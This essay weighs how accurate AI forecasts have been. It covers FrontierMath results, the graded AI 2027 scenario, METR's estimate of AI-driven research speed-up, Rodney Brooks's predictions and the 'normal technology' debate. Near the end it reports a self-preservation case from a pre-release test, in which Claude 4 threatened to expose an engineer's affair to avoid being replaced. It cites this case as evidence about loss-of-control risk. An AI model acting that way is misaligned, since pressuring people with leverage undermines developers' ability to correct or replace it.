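FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with checkable answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming. Todd, a writer more bullish than most forecasters, did not expect AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath until 2030. If a skeptical reader in 2025 had halved his 32% forecast to 16%, it would have been even further from the actual result.

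Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he expected a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. When scores are low, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a small early gain can signal a large one later.

But he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or total economic output by now. Over the same 18 months, they greatly underestimated what AI could do, so no single discount could have corrected both sets of forecasts.

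Todd's timing somewhat exaggerates how much forecasters underestimated AI. He wrote in October, but many of the forecasts he discussed were for the end of December. We can tell that a forecast was too low as soon as AI passes the predicted level, but we can't tell that one was too high until the deadline. His own median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

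Forecasts made only a year ahead were also much more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the score was 40.7%. For simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. On a test of hacking skills, the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. The longer-range forecasts for FrontierMath were therefore much further off than the one-year forecasts, which fits the importance of time horizon in the older record.

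### Grading "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how AI systems might automate AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. Like *EPIC 2014*, it is a detailed story, so it was very unlikely to come true in full. But it included many measurable predictions. Kokotajlo and colleagues treated 2027 as the most likely single year, though their median date was somewhat later.

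In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025. It divided the progress that had occurred by the progress it had predicted, rather than marking each prediction true or false. Measured quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule.

The average hides large differences between predictions. AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The company's value reached $500 billion in October instead of June. The average also depends on how the predictions are weighted. Weighting them equally gives 75%, but nearly half of the 15 predictions were about computing hardware, so the published figure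 averages by category instead.

One central version of the forecast put the arrival of a superhuman programmer in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, those 23 months become about 35, and the date moves to March 2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimated pace to roughly 70–90%, which moves the date to between May 2027 and January 2028.

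By the same measure, AI progressed toward passing a GCSE at 39% of the pace BT predicted, and computers progressed toward being as smart as people at about 45% of the pace Pearson predicted, even counting only written reasoning. These two cases exclude claims that never came true, so they understate how wrong the old forecasts were. Even so, today's forecasts of AI's abilities seem to need a smaller correction than the old ones did.

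In November the authors concluded that AI was speeding up its own development sooner than they had expected. Their main evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on 11 weeks of access to company data and interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put the speed-up due to AI five months ahead of the scenario.

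That conclusion depends heavily on METR's best guess. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the data comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

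The authors moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. Even under their most aggressive model in August, a speed-up as large as the one they inferred three months later had less than a 4% chance. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had expected research bottlenecks, commercial pressures and government intervention to make progress slower. After a year, it found many of the scenario's predictions uncomfortably close to reality. This is a reason to take the scenario's predictions about AI research seriously, though it hardly tests what the authors expect superintelligence to do afterwards.

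### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba, has long been a skeptic. On January 1, 2018, he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI, robots and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. By *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (Brooks, 2023), he had marked 14 as accurate and one as too pessimistic, and had begun marking some as too optimistic.

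Brooks was right to be cautious about cars and physical robots. In 2018 people accused him of pessimism for predicting that electric cars would not reach 30% of US sales before 2027. The electric share in 2025 was below 8.5%. He also predicted that no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. In mid-2026 he wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that he had seen no reliable demonstration of even one of these tasks, and that he thought such a robot would arrive much later than 2028.

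A "no earlier than" prediction succeeds if nothing happens before the date, so many of these were easier to get right than a prediction of a breakthrough. They were still useful in 2018, when several companies were promising driverless cars within two or three years. He has also graded seven predictions for 2026 to 2028 before their deadlines, because he thinks too little time remains for the outcome to change. He is probably right about all seven, but a strict grader would wait for the deadlines to pass.

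Waymo is a harder case for Brooks, who predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would offer arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a limited area. Waymo's service already looks very much like that. He has kept the prediction open, in a category he calls "hemming and hawing". He argues that Waymo has not delivered what companies promised, because remote staff can give the cars instructions and gig workers close doors that passengers leave open.

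That is a skeptic doing what Kurzweil did when he read "common" generously. Brooks admits this openly, though, and he made another of his predictions harder to get right. He had said that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the largest US cities before 2028, and he now counts services with remote help as driverless. He still expects to be right, because Waymo planned to be in only ten cities by the end of 2026.

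### Does the old record apply to AI?

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case that AI will spread like earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they expect AI to bring very large changes. They disagree with people who treat AI as an autonomous superintelligence that will transform society by itself.

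*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) separates the invention of a technology from the development of useful products, and both from the long process in which people and organizations change how they work. It argues that this last process limits the pace of change more than AI's capabilities do. The mid-2000s record supports this argument: shops still employed cashiers years after self-checkout worked. Employers who have AI agents must likewise still decide who checks the output and who is responsible for mistakes.

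The main reply is that a kiosk can only take orders. If a cashier moves to the kitchen, the kiosk can't take over that job too. A system that does general mental work might do both jobs, but nobody has yet been able to test that part of Brain's argument. *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) argues that the whole dispute depends on whether AI can eventually do everything a person can. If it can, no jobs remain for people to move into. The post proposes reaching that point by paying people to record themselves doing a task and adding the recordings to the next round of training.

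This argument moves too quickly from what machines can do to whether they will replace workers. People may want a human teacher or judge even if a machine does the work just as well, and laws may require one. But the argument does make the old base rates a weaker guide, because they come from machines that each did one job.

Critics also point out that AI can speed up AI research. Kiosks could not speed up their own development, so the mid-2000s offer no comparison. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) accepts that such self-improvement could break the pattern. He expects his framework to hold until some discontinuity occurs, but doubts that any single lab achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work.

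The disagreement makes a large difference to the probability of Amodei's claim. Lifland and his colleagues now give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If we take 50%, and then give adoption and the employment effect 60% each because the AI can do whole jobs, the probability is 18%, more than four times the estimate above. Someone who accepts both their forecast and theahura's argument would put it higher.

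Evidence from workplaces would do more to settle this than another solved theorem or a higher benchmark score, since both sides expect capabilities to keep rising. By Todd's figures, AI assisted with only 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, though that was above the 4% forecasters had expected. Narayanan and Kapoor will look right if that share grows slowly while models improve quickly, and if employment in exposed occupations keeps pace with employment elsewhere. Their critics will look right if experienced workers begin to lose jobs as well as young ones, and if AI takes over new tasks within a year or two of companies creating them.

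How much to discount predictions about AI research depends on whether the speed-up METR measured continues, appears at other companies, and extends to work without clear answers. If it fades because researchers lack computing power or can't run experiments fast enough, the old pattern of delays will be a better guide.

For now, the mid-2000s record seems a reasonable starting point for judging predictions about AI adoption and jobs, because both still depend on companies, budgets and laws, as they did then. It is a poor guide to what AI will be able to do, because recent forecasts of AI's abilities have mostly been too cautious.

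### Predictions with no past cases

Some predictions concern events that have never happened, such as AI causing human extinction or people permanently losing control of AI systems. The rule of succession gives no useful answer for these, because the result depends on what we count as a case. If we count the roughly 80 years since the first electronic computers, all without such a catastrophe, the rule gives a 1 in 82 chance of one in the next year. If we count ten powerful technologies that did not end humanity, it gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next one will. Extinction also could never enter the record as a prediction that came true, because nobody would be left to record it.

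A reader therefore has to judge these warnings by the steps in their argument, rather than by Brain's mistakes about cashiers or the success of recent forecasts about mathematics. Some of those steps do have evidence. Before releasing Claude 4 in 2025, Anthropic gave it access to emails suggesting that it would soon be replaced. According to Axios, the model threatened to reveal an affair by the engineer responsible for replacing it. That shows a model can act against its developers' wishes in an artificial test, but we would also need to know how often this happens in ordinary use, whether developers can detect it, and whether a much more capable model could avoid being shut down.

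Deferring to the best forecasters doesn't settle how much to discount AI predictions, because they disagree widely. In a large forecasting tournament on existential risks, the median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* later found that the two groups were almost equally accurate on short-term questions that had been resolved. Both did much better than the public, but neither beat simple algorithms. Their record so far gives no reason to prefer one group's estimate of extinction to the other's.
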